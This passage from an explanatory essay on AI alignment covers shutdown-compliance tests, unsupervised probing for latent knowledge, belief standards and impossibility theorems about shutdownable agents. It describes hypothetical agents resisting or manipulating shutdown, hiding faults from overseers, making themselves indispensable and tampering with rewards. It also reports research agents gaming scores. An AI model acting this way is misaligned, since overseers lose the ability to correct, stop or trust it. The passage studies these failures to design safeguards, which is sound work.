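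ShutdownMod tests the first of the five shutdown desiderata. The planted requests also bear on the fifth, since an agent that stops for a fake request abandons its work when nobody with authority has asked it to. The tests do not cover the other three. Thornley and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score even if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism where the agent can tamper with it, as Schlatter and colleagues did. That would test the second item. Even for the first item, the test records only the model's reply, and a reply that agrees to stop doesn't establish that anything has shut down for good.

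### What a perfect score establishes

Four of the seven models, including Fable 5, had no failures on SWE-chat in 3,000 tests each. If the tests were independent, this would be good evidence that these models' failure rates are not much above 0.1%, because a model that failed once in every thousand tests would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. But the tests come from only 50 conversations. If a model's response depended entirely on the conversation, the 3,000 tests would provide no more evidence than 50, and a model with a failure rate of nearly 6% would still have a 5% chance of passing them all.

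This kind of calculation also applies only to situations like those in the sample. For example, Fable 5's 0% on Terminal-Bench rose to 23% when the signature check was missing. The shutdown desiderata are supposed to hold in every situation, including those nobody can safely stage, such as an agent with real power over its operators. So no number of successes can establish that a model satisfies the first item, but one failure shows that it doesn't, provided the request was clear and the model knew how to comply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

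A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. To see how likely this was, Thornley and his co-authors had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, the average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests were very hard to tell from real use, at least for these two judges. That makes the SWE-chat results more believable, although the models under test might notice things that the judges missed.

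Behavioural tests also give the same score to a model with no reason to resist shutdown and to one that sees no effective way to resist, although the shutdown list treats the two cases differently.

### Failures with a benchmark

Even an imperfect score gives people something to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), but not shutdown resistance.

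For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their scores. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one GPU, and a run could last up to 48 hours.

The scoring works much like a list of desiderata. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closes. They then take the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33%, but it scores 0. They also reject any method that significantly damages the model's general abilities, which excludes some trivial solutions, such as a model too damaged to do anything harmful. They keep one benchmark hidden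 from the agents to check that the improvement isn't limited to the benchmarks the agents worked on.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, and for each failure the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. These gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Improvements from training against only one benchmark did not generalise, which is a good reason to measure an item in several ways.

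Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

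Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating in their agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from these cases, but Chen and colleagues warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Problems without one

Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with eliciting latent knowledge, which they class as hard to supervise. An agent can't use a benchmark to check whether it has found a direct translator for facts that people can't observe, so someone has to judge whether a proposal is good.

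In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had a model write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a confident and clear preference, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

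The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. It also treats the researchers' opinions as the right answers, so a model with better judgement would lose marks where it disagreed with them. On LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, models that do very well on other benchmarks did poorly here, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on them to pick research directions.

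Chen's agents didn't need especially good judgement, because they could try about 150 ideas and keep whichever scored best. Without a score, a bad choice of direction can waste months, perhaps without anyone noticing. So it would be too simple to conclude that AI agents can do alignment research but can't judge it.

This is a strong practical argument for stating a problem in a form that can be checked. ARC similarly replaced its search for a reporter that outputs what a model "knows" with the goal of estimating a model's behaviour more accurately than sampling does. Where no such restatement exists, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that both people and agents miss. Developers would then fail to align their next system while believing they had succeeded.

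Items with a benchmark are also likely to get most of the attention, whether or not they matter most. A model trained only to do well on ShutdownMod might stop promptly whenever someone asked. It might also learn to reassure its operators so that they rarely asked, and its score would not reflect that.

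## Finding a property the list has left out

ShutdownMod would miss a model that talks its operators out of asking it to shut down, but the second shutdown desideratum excludes that model, so the gap is in the test. A list of desiderata can also have gaps, which you find by looking for something that meets every item but nobody would accept.

### The procedure

1. Look for a bad solution that meets every item.
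2. Say what is wrong with it, in terms general enough to cover similar cases.
3. Add the weakest property that excludes it.
4. Check that good solutions still meet the list.

For example, the weakest property that excludes the do-nothing agent is that the agent does some useful work. This is much weaker than "maximise U_N". A property stronger than necessary may exclude solutions people would want, which was Thorstad's complaint about the ban on causing shutdown.

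### Consistency as a test for knowledge

A solution to eliciting latent knowledge needs a way to distinguish what a model knows from everything else it represents. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this without labelled answers by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, and a probe reads the resulting activations, the numbers inside the network. The probe is a small classifier that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no). Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

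[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it has a trivial solution, a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues added the second term, which rewards confidence, to exclude that probe. With both terms, the 0.5 probe scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while a probe that answers 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The confidence term alone would also have a trivial solution, a probe that answers 0 to everything, which the consistency term penalizes.

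Another risk was that a probe might learn to detect the last word, since the most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To prevent this, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text before training, and did the same for the "No" texts.

They tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. With one model excluded because it had trained on most of the test material, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (corrected for any bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. In another test, they placed a run of wrong answers before each question. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS was detecting something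 other than what the model was about to say.

Burns and colleagues thought few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way. If so, consistency and confidence would be nearly enough to identify knowledge.

### What else is consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no property of a question can meet both conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The conditions therefore don't favor a probe that tracks the correct answer over one that tracks whether the number of letters is even.

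A second theorem shows that, under a version of the loss that treats "yes" and "no" alike, any probe can be altered to give any answers without changing its loss. The theorems prove only that such probes exist. Most of them may not be linear probes, and training may never find them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what training does find. Their main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and they trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did CCS from many of its starting points, sometimes with 100% accuracy.

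In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the examples in the prompt showed Alice always misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on texts about companies while doing well on other topics, though the simpler methods mostly classified the company texts correctly.

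Farquhar and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the probes tracked Alice's opinion itself. In the film-review experiment, a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the text. Either way, it wasn't detecting the model's knowledge of the review.

Consistency doesn't rule out these impostors because it only concerns how answers relate to one another, not how they relate to the world or to what the model does. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that further consistency conditions would not help much, because a simulated person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. Representing what different people believe helps a language model predict what they will write.

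### What has been found since

The models in both papers are several generations old, and CCS is no longer the only method of its kind, but the basic problem remains. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence term had a different effect from the one intended. When they ruled out the trivial solution by other means and then removed the term, accuracy on statements about cities fell from 99% to 67%. With the confidence term alone, accuracy was 98%.

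They explain that the term favours probes along the directions in which the activations vary most. Truth is often one of these directions, because the two texts in a pair are written to differ in truth, but with other data the term leads the probe to "Banana" instead. The item was added to exclude one useless probe, but it also favoured whatever was most prominent, so it is worth testing an item's other effects before keeping it.

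A later method searches for a set of labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that the method fails when the wanted concept isn't prominent to the model. In its example, the "better" poem in each pair is always the one that mentions the sun. The model has no information about this preference, so searching for consistent labels can't reveal it.

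In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including some trained on easy questions with known answers. Most of the methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even when prompted about factual correctness. None did reliably well when another property was more prominent than truth. Combining methods helped only partly.

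Labelled answers don't automatically solve the problem either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to play a game in which they tell an ally a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the game calls for, because the two are always the same in those conversations, though they are always opposite with rivals. Jayabahu measured how well each probe ranked cases by the true bit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is exactly backwards. On a model that always lied to rivals, the probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

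Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The comparison is imperfect because the better probe also had about twice as many examples and may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. But it shows that one can look for a missing property by finding cases where the thing one wants and something that only resembles it give different answers. People can't label such cases when they involve facts that nobody can check, which is the original difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

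### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a longer list. For something inside a model to count as a belief, they require:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where people know the answer and expect the model to know it;
- coherence: it respects logic, so that it fits together across negations, combinations and rephrasings of a statement;
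- uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects;
- use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Each requirement is a matter of degree, and each excludes something that can get past others:

| Impostor | Why it looks like a belief | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt ends in "Banana" | It gives opposite answers to "Yes" and "No" | Accuracy |
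| A pattern that matches truth only in sentences without "not" | It is accurate on sentences of that kind | Coherence |
| A pattern that tracks truth about numbers but not cities | It is accurate and coherent about numbers | Uniformity |
| What most Westerners believe | It agrees with the truth on settled questions in many subjects | Use, if the model relies on something else |

The second impostor is a real case. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on correctly labeled statements such as "Penguins can fly", but included no negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein found that accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to 40–60% when they added negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) raises the possibility that the drop was due more to the language model under study than to the probes. If so, the requirement would still be sensible, but the failure would be weaker evidence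 about the method.

Accuracy was partly a compromise. In principle, a belief only has to be reasonable given the evidence, so requiring accuracy could exclude genuine beliefs that are reasonable but wrong, such as those a model might form when trained on false information. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy anyway because reasonableness is much harder to test, but they limit the requirement to questions on which the model should have true beliefs. This is the fourth step of the procedure, and here it narrows the item instead of deleting it.

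Use, meaning whether the model relies on a belief to produce its output, is the hardest property to check. Researchers can test it by altering the supposed belief and seeing whether the model's behaviour gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model appears to believe that umbrellas keep people dry and recommends one for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activations towards "false" for that belief and it recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the belief. But such tests cover only a few tasks, and nobody has a full account of how a model produces its output. Evidence of use also doesn't show that a model is honest, because a deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

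Recent evidence on the four desiderata is mixed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' probabilities are rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments would usually make them so. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds less uniformity than earlier work suggested. In some early layers of a Llama model, a probe trained on simple statements about cities ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, though this problem disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic, a truth direction appeared only in later layers.

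*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated probability with a belief inferred from many of its responses. In the best models, the stated probability has over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other answers. This is encouraging for ordinary questions, but it doesn't show what a model would report if it had a reason to mislead.

### What the shutdown list leaves out

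The shutdown list also has gaps. A utility-indifferent agent, which receives exact compensation for being shut down, already fails the item on successors. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt describe two further faults that the list doesn't cover. The agent has no reason to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down, so it may let the button's wire corrode. It also has no reason to make sure that its overseers give it the right instruction, so if they leave it running because they don't know about a fault, it may not tell them.

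Either fault can occur without the agent having a reason to prevent a button press, so the second desideratum doesn't exclude them. The list forbids the agent from interfering with shutdown but doesn't require it to help. One could add an item for each fault, and Holtman's sixth item, on maintaining the shutdown equipment, already covers the wire.

Under one such repair, called causal indifference, the agent plans for both possible instructions but disregards its own influence on which one arrives. It therefore prepares to shut down and avoids building successors it can't stop, but still has no reason to inform its overseers. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulation earns the agent more reward but sometimes stops a person from requesting a shutdown they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever instruction follows. On average, the person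 would have been better off if the agent had been shut down from the start.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt took a different approach and asked what the conditions should guarantee. Their answer is that the human should benefit, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0, where 0 stands for some neutral level. They prove that three conditions are enough:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down with certainty. This includes requests that the human would not in fact have made.
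- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information they have, it would be better for them than letting the agent continue. The agent has to ensure that this is so.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

The proof divides the situations the human might face into two groups. In the first, shutdown would be better for the human than letting the agent continue. A vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. In the second, the human does at least as well as they would with shutdown. On average, then, the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down. Caution guarantees that always shutting down has an average value of at least 0, so the human's average outcome is also at least 0.

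Suppose the warehouse agent has a fault on half of all days. It is worth −10 to its owner on those days and 8 on the others. Switching it off is normally worth 0.

| | Good day | Faulty day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| No obedience: the agent ignores the request | 8 | −10 | −1 |
| No vigilance: the agent always reports that all is well, and the owner believes it | 8 | −10 | −1 |
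| No caution: switching the agent off would now cost the owner 12 | 8 | −10 | −1 |

In the last row, the agent might have made itself the only holder of the owner's records. The owner is vigilant and the agent would obey, but on a faulty day the owner loses less by putting up with the fault than by shutting the agent down. The caution requirement excludes agents that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable.

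Requiring only that the agent shut down whenever it should would allow unacceptable behavior. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the opposite of the instruction they would have given, then does the opposite of what they say. The two reversals cancel out, so it shuts down at the right times. But if the user's wishes changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would fail them.

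Another theorem shows why obedience and vigilance have to be so strict. An agent that meets both conditions never leaves the human worse off than shutdown would, even if the human's values and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make the human less vigilant. If an agent may disobey even occasionally, or let vigilance lapse, some change in the human's values can make the resulting harm arbitrarily large. Nayebi stresses that the converse doesn't hold, so a particular agent may still do good without meeting the conditions.

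The conditions describe behaviour, while the 2015 list concerns incentives. This makes them easier to test, since nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises utility. They also apply to an agent and a person together, so the same agent could meet them with an attentive engineer and fail to meet them with a tired one.

Running the procedure on this new list finds more bad solutions. Carey and Everitt's own example is an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the good outweighs the harm, a vigilant human may let the agent continue.

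The warehouse provides another example. Suppose a fault costs the owner 6 instead of 10, and the agent still reports every day that all is well. The report never changes, so the owner can't learn about faults from it. Leaving the agent running is worth 1 on average, so a vigilant owner may leave it on. All three conditions hold, although the agent has hidden every fault and the owner gets 1 instead of 4. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't withhold information to avoid shutdown, but by their definition this one does. The weakest property that rules out this agent is probably that the agent tells its overseers anything that would change whether they ask it to stop.

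### When to stop adding items

CCS shows how a list can grow by one item for each failure. Its designers subtracted averages to keep the probe from simply detecting the last word of each text, and added the confidence term to rule out a probe that always outputs 0.5. After Farquhar and colleagues published their results, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) added a correction that groups similar pairs of texts and normalises each group separately. Each step made sense, but a list built this way may describe only past failures.

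One way to check whether an item is general is to set aside some known failures while drafting it, much as Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents. An item written with "Banana" in mind is general if it also excludes Alice's opinion. If it excludes only "Banana" and "Shed", the next distraction will need its own item.

A writer can also ask whether a whole kind of property is bound to fail. Farquhar and colleagues' argument about simulated people suggests that adding consistency conditions one at a time won't single out a model's own knowledge. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem gives a similar reason not to expect feedback on behaviour alone to guarantee honesty. A writer relying on either approach should look for a different kind of property.

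The best reason to stop adding items is a proof that the existing ones together secure the list's purpose. Carey and Everitt have such a proof for benefit to the human, so that purpose needs no further item, though the hidden faults show that people may want more than benefit. A large difficulty remains within the items, because vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. Developers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt accept this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or penalties for effects that are large or hard to reverse. Nobody has shown that these approximations are close enough for the guarantee to hold.

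Sometimes it is right to leave a plausible item off the list. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be stable over time, as people's mostly are. They left this out because philosophers disagree about whether rational belief requires it, and because researchers had no developed way to measure it with probes. It was also unclear what stability should mean for a model whose weights are still changing in training. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* has since proposed a measure, which weakens the practical objection. To justify adding the item, someone would still need to find an impostor that meets the other four requirements and fails only this one.

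## Proving that the properties cannot all hold

Each property added to a list can rule out more solutions, and eventually none may be left. The list is then jointly unsatisfiable, even if each property is easy to satisfy on its own.

Suppose someone wants a whole number that is even, prime and greater than 2. Any two of these requirements are compatible: 2 is even and prime, 3 is prime and greater than 2, and 4 is even and greater than 2. Checking the first million numbers would turn up none that meets all three, but it wouldn't show that no such number exists. A one-line proof does show this, because any even number greater than 2 is divisible by 2 and so isn't prime.

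Soares and colleagues were still testing proposals one at a time when they published their list of desiderata for shutdown. So was ARC in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which called ELK unsolved in the worst case because ARC could describe a way for every strategy it had thought of to fail. We learn little about the next proposal from the failure of the last one. Thornley, Nayebi, and Friedl and colleagues have since tried to prove results about whole classes of proposals.

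### How to read an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem, whether about AI agents or voting rules, has the form "if these assumptions hold, nothing has all of these properties". The assumptions and properties have the same logical status, because the theorem shows only that they can't all be true together. A reader can therefore list them together and mark the ones that the original desiderata require. If all of them are marked, the problem has no solution. Otherwise, any solution must violate at least one unmarked assumption or property, which narrows the search.

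Many of a theorem's assumptions appear outside its statement, in a definition or in the description of the environment, so listing them all takes some care. The theorem's version of a property may also differ from the original desideratum. It helps to remove the assumptions one at a time and check how much of the proof still holds, since an assumption that yields the conclusion almost by itself deserves the most scrutiny. Small differences in wording also affect the strength of the result. "The agent will fail in every environment" is a much stronger claim than "the agent will fail in some environment", and "the agent may fail" is weaker still.

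### A conflict nobody has proved

An impact measure is a penalty on side effects, meant to stop an AI from making large changes that nobody asked for. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on such measures, mostly agreed with a point she credited to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, that no impact measure can be both useful and independent of human values. Shah's fuller version has three desiderata: the measure should not depend on human values, should prevent every catastrophic plan, and should leave the AI able to do useful work.

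Here too, any two of the desiderata are compatible. A measure that forbids every action is value-free and safe, and one that penalises nothing is value-free and useful. A measure based on complete knowledge of what people want could be safe and useful. An example from the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, shows the trouble with asking for all three. He imagined somebody steering the climate so that a hurricane hits an important city, and asked what distinguishes this from other changes to the world, apart from how much people care about it.

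One can turn this into something like a proof by comparing two worlds that differ only in what the inhabitants of a valley want. In one they want to stay, and in the other they have asked an AI to flood the valley for a reservoir. A value-free measure must give the flood the same penalty in both worlds. A penalty large enough to prevent the flood makes the AI useless to the people who want a reservoir, and a smaller one permits a catastrophe for the people who want to stay.

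But this argument assumes that "safe" means safe for people with any values, and that "useful" means able to do whatever they ask. If an impact measure only has to allow some useful tasks and be safe for people whose values are roughly like ours, the conflict no longer follows. Shah, who did not claim to have a proof, wanted anyone proposing an impact measure to explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. That seems the right way to use a conflict that nobody has proved.

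### Thornley's first theorem

Thornley proves that agents with certain kinds of preferences will interfere with their shutdown button. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. A press shuts the agent down immediately. The agent's actions change only the probability of a press, so it gives up nothing by interfering. The agent has preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible history (a full sequence of events and actions).

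The theorem has six conditions. In Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, the agent must pursue goals competently, so we can ask which of the conditions a competent agent must meet.

| Condition | What it means | Does competence require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | No |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and judges its present actions accordingly | Nearly: an agent that never looks one step ahead could hardly be useful |
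| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, apart from the results | No |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between things the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it | Perhaps not |
| Transitivity | If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z | Perhaps not |
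| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | Nearly: Thornley considers it basic to sensible action under uncertainty |

In setting up the framework, Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one. This belongs in the column of assumptions too, because without it the theorem would apply only to what agents prefer and not to what they do.

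To illustrate the proof, suppose the agent would rather keep running than shut down. The chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 30% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent a press and 90% if the agent tries to cause one.

1. Once somebody has pressed the button, what follows is the same whatever the agent did, except for the record of what it did. The agent doesn't care about that record, so it is indifferent between the three pressed outcomes. For the same reason, it is indifferent between the three unpressed outcomes.
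2. By Transitivity, it therefore prefers the unpressed outcome to the pressed one whichever action it takes.
3. By Better Chances, it prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 70% or a 10% chance.
4. By Backward Induction, it sees its three actions as offering exactly these chances. So it tries to prevent the press, every time.

Option Set Independence lets Thornley discuss the agent's preferences throughout without listing its other options. If the agent prefers to shut down, the same steps show that it always tries to get the shutdown button pressed.

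The theorem is more general than those from 2015 because it doesn't assume a utility function. It also doesn't rule out an agent that has no preference about whether somebody presses the button.

The third condition is the most natural one to break, by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this could give much assurance. Suppose developers penalise the agent whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, until it reliably stops. It may have learned to avoid interference in general, or only to avoid blocking people's way. In the second case, it might still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Nobody can currently tell which a model has learned. Even a general dislike of interference may be too weak to stop the agent from interfering if it finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve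 its goals.

### What usefulness and patience add

The second theorem concerns how often an agent could lack a preference about the button. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. An agent satisfies Completeness if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it is indifferent between them, so it also prefers anything better than X to Y.

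In Thornley's example, an agent discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run, which a button press ends early, or a long run. The agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, as a useful agent should. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4. It must then prefer a long run with 5 facts to that short run, and the short run to a long run with 3. So it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to cause or prevent the button press.

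The fixed reward *c* had the same weakness. Thornley admits that the example with 36 pairs is artificially precise, since a useful agent doesn't need to rank every run this neatly. But an agent with many preferences between runs of the same length will still have many preferences between runs of different lengths.

The third theorem considers whether interference requires too great a sacrifice to be worthwhile for agents that are willing to give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than 50 at the first and none at the second, which takes only modest patience. Suppose also that it doesn't mind whether the button press comes right after the first step or after a second step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering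 50 facts at the first and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts to avoid the shutdown.

The general argument uses two histories: *T*, in which the agent carries on, and *S*, which is the same until a press of the shutdown button ends it. A patient agent prefers some variant *T*⁺, with less at an early step and more later, to *T*. It also prefers *T* to some variant *T*⁻, with more early and less later. By Completeness, it finds *T* at least as good as *S*, or *S* at least as good as *T*. In the first case it prefers *T*⁺ to *S*, so it accepts an early loss to avoid shutdown. In the second it prefers *S* to *T*⁻, so it accepts an early loss to cause shutdown. A more patient agent will accept a larger loss.

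This trade-off doesn't prove that no agent can meet Thornley's three-item list. The third theorem concerns preferences between histories. Whether an agent ever gets the chance to avoid shutdown by making that sacrifice depends on its situation, and designers could try to keep the required sacrifice large. It's also unclear whether competence requires Completeness, which Thornley has since explored giving up.

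Given the theorems, no one can be more confident that an agent won't interfere with its button than they are that the agent breaks at least one of the conditions.

### Nayebi's tampering action

Nayebi states a result that sounds stronger. It concerns agents that maximise a single stream of rewards, with each step counting for a fixed fraction of the one before. According to the result, no such reward stream can meet all five of the 2015 desiderata across a certain class of environments. Each environment in the class has three special features:

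- an action by which the agent switches itself off, after which it receives 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice as high as its best genuine reward;
- catastrophic states, which people consider terrible but which give the agent a positive reward.

The proof depends almost entirely on the tampering action. Suppose the best genuine reward is 1 per step and each step counts 90% as much as the one before. Without tampering, the agent can get at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If tampering gives a reward of 3 per step, the total is 30, so the agent tampers at the first opportunity, whatever its designers wanted to encourage. From then on it has no reason to pursue its original goal, contrary to item 5. The designers can't prevent this by offering larger rewards, because the tampering reward is by definition more than twice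 the largest genuine one.

One might try penalizing the agent for tampering. In the proof, the inflated reward starts at the step when the agent tampers, so a penalty for that step is never counted. If the inflated reward started one step later, as the wording of the assumption suggests, a large enough penalty would deter the agent. But that penalty would still fail in another environment in the class where tampering yielded more reward.

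The catastrophes contribute much less. To show that the agent will seek them out, Nayebi adds a state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe and that gives half as much reward per step as tampering. But an agent that can tamper already gets more reward that way, so it has no need to go through a catastrophe.

Without the tampering action, the example would show an agent pursuing a bad goal. The 2015 list allows for this, because U_N may be a bad goal. Nayebi's paraphrase makes U_N the *intended* utility function, so the same behaviour looks like a violation of item 5.

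The action for switching off contributes least to the proof. Nobody in these environments asks the agent to switch off, so an agent that stays on is doing what item 3 requires. The claimed breaches are of items 2 and 5 only. The case for a breach of item 2 is weak because the environments contain no button, so the agent cannot prevent people from pressing one.

The result therefore assumes two things that the 2015 list doesn't require: that tampering can yield a higher reward than any genuine one, and that the agent values whatever reward it receives. An agent that judges the future by its present utility function has no reason to tamper, because inflating its reward doesn't deliver any parcels. Nayebi's result is a good warning about agents that maximise the reward they receive, but it doesn't show that the five desiderata conflict.

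### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi's repair gives the agent separate objectives for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and its task. The proof concerns a game with a single round, in which the agent first sends a message. It can then act at once, which disables the switch, or switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow the action or switch the agent off.

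Waiting scores +1 on deference, and either alternative scores −1. Truthfulness scores +1 if every sentence in the message is true and −1 otherwise. The low-impact score ranges from −1 to 0, and the task score from −*B* to *B*. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The theorem requires certain gaps between the weights.

For example, Nayebi's conditions hold when *B* is 10, impact is either 0 or −1, and the weights are 70 for deference, 50 for the switch, 40 for truthfulness, 30 for low impact and 1 for the task.

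| Choice | Its lowest possible total | Alternative | Highest possible total of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 − 40 − 30 − 10 = −10 | Act at once or switch off | −70 + 40 + 10 = −20 |
| Wait and tell the truth | 70 + 40 − 30 − 10 = 70 | Wait and lie | 70 − 40 + 10 = 40 |
| Wait, tell the truth and have no impact | 70 + 40 − 10 = 100 | Wait, tell the truth and have an impact | 70 + 40 − 30 + 10 = 90 |

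In each row, the worst result of the safer choice is better than the best result of the alternative. The agent therefore waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero, however valuable the task is.

A weighted sum is a single number, so Nayebi's earlier impossibility result, which was about agents that maximise a single reward, seems to apply here too. In a 2026 revision, Nayebi says the agent avoids the impossibility because the gaps let the four safety objectives dominate the task. The gaps do protect the safety objectives from the task, but the agent escapes the impossibility mainly because the game has no tampering action. If the game had one whose reward was more than twice the highest possible total, an agent that valued the reward it received would take it, whatever the weights. The revision also adds a penalty for changes to the agent's own objectives, which would help only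 if the agent judged tampering by the objectives it had beforehand.

The theorem's versions of the items also differ from the originals:

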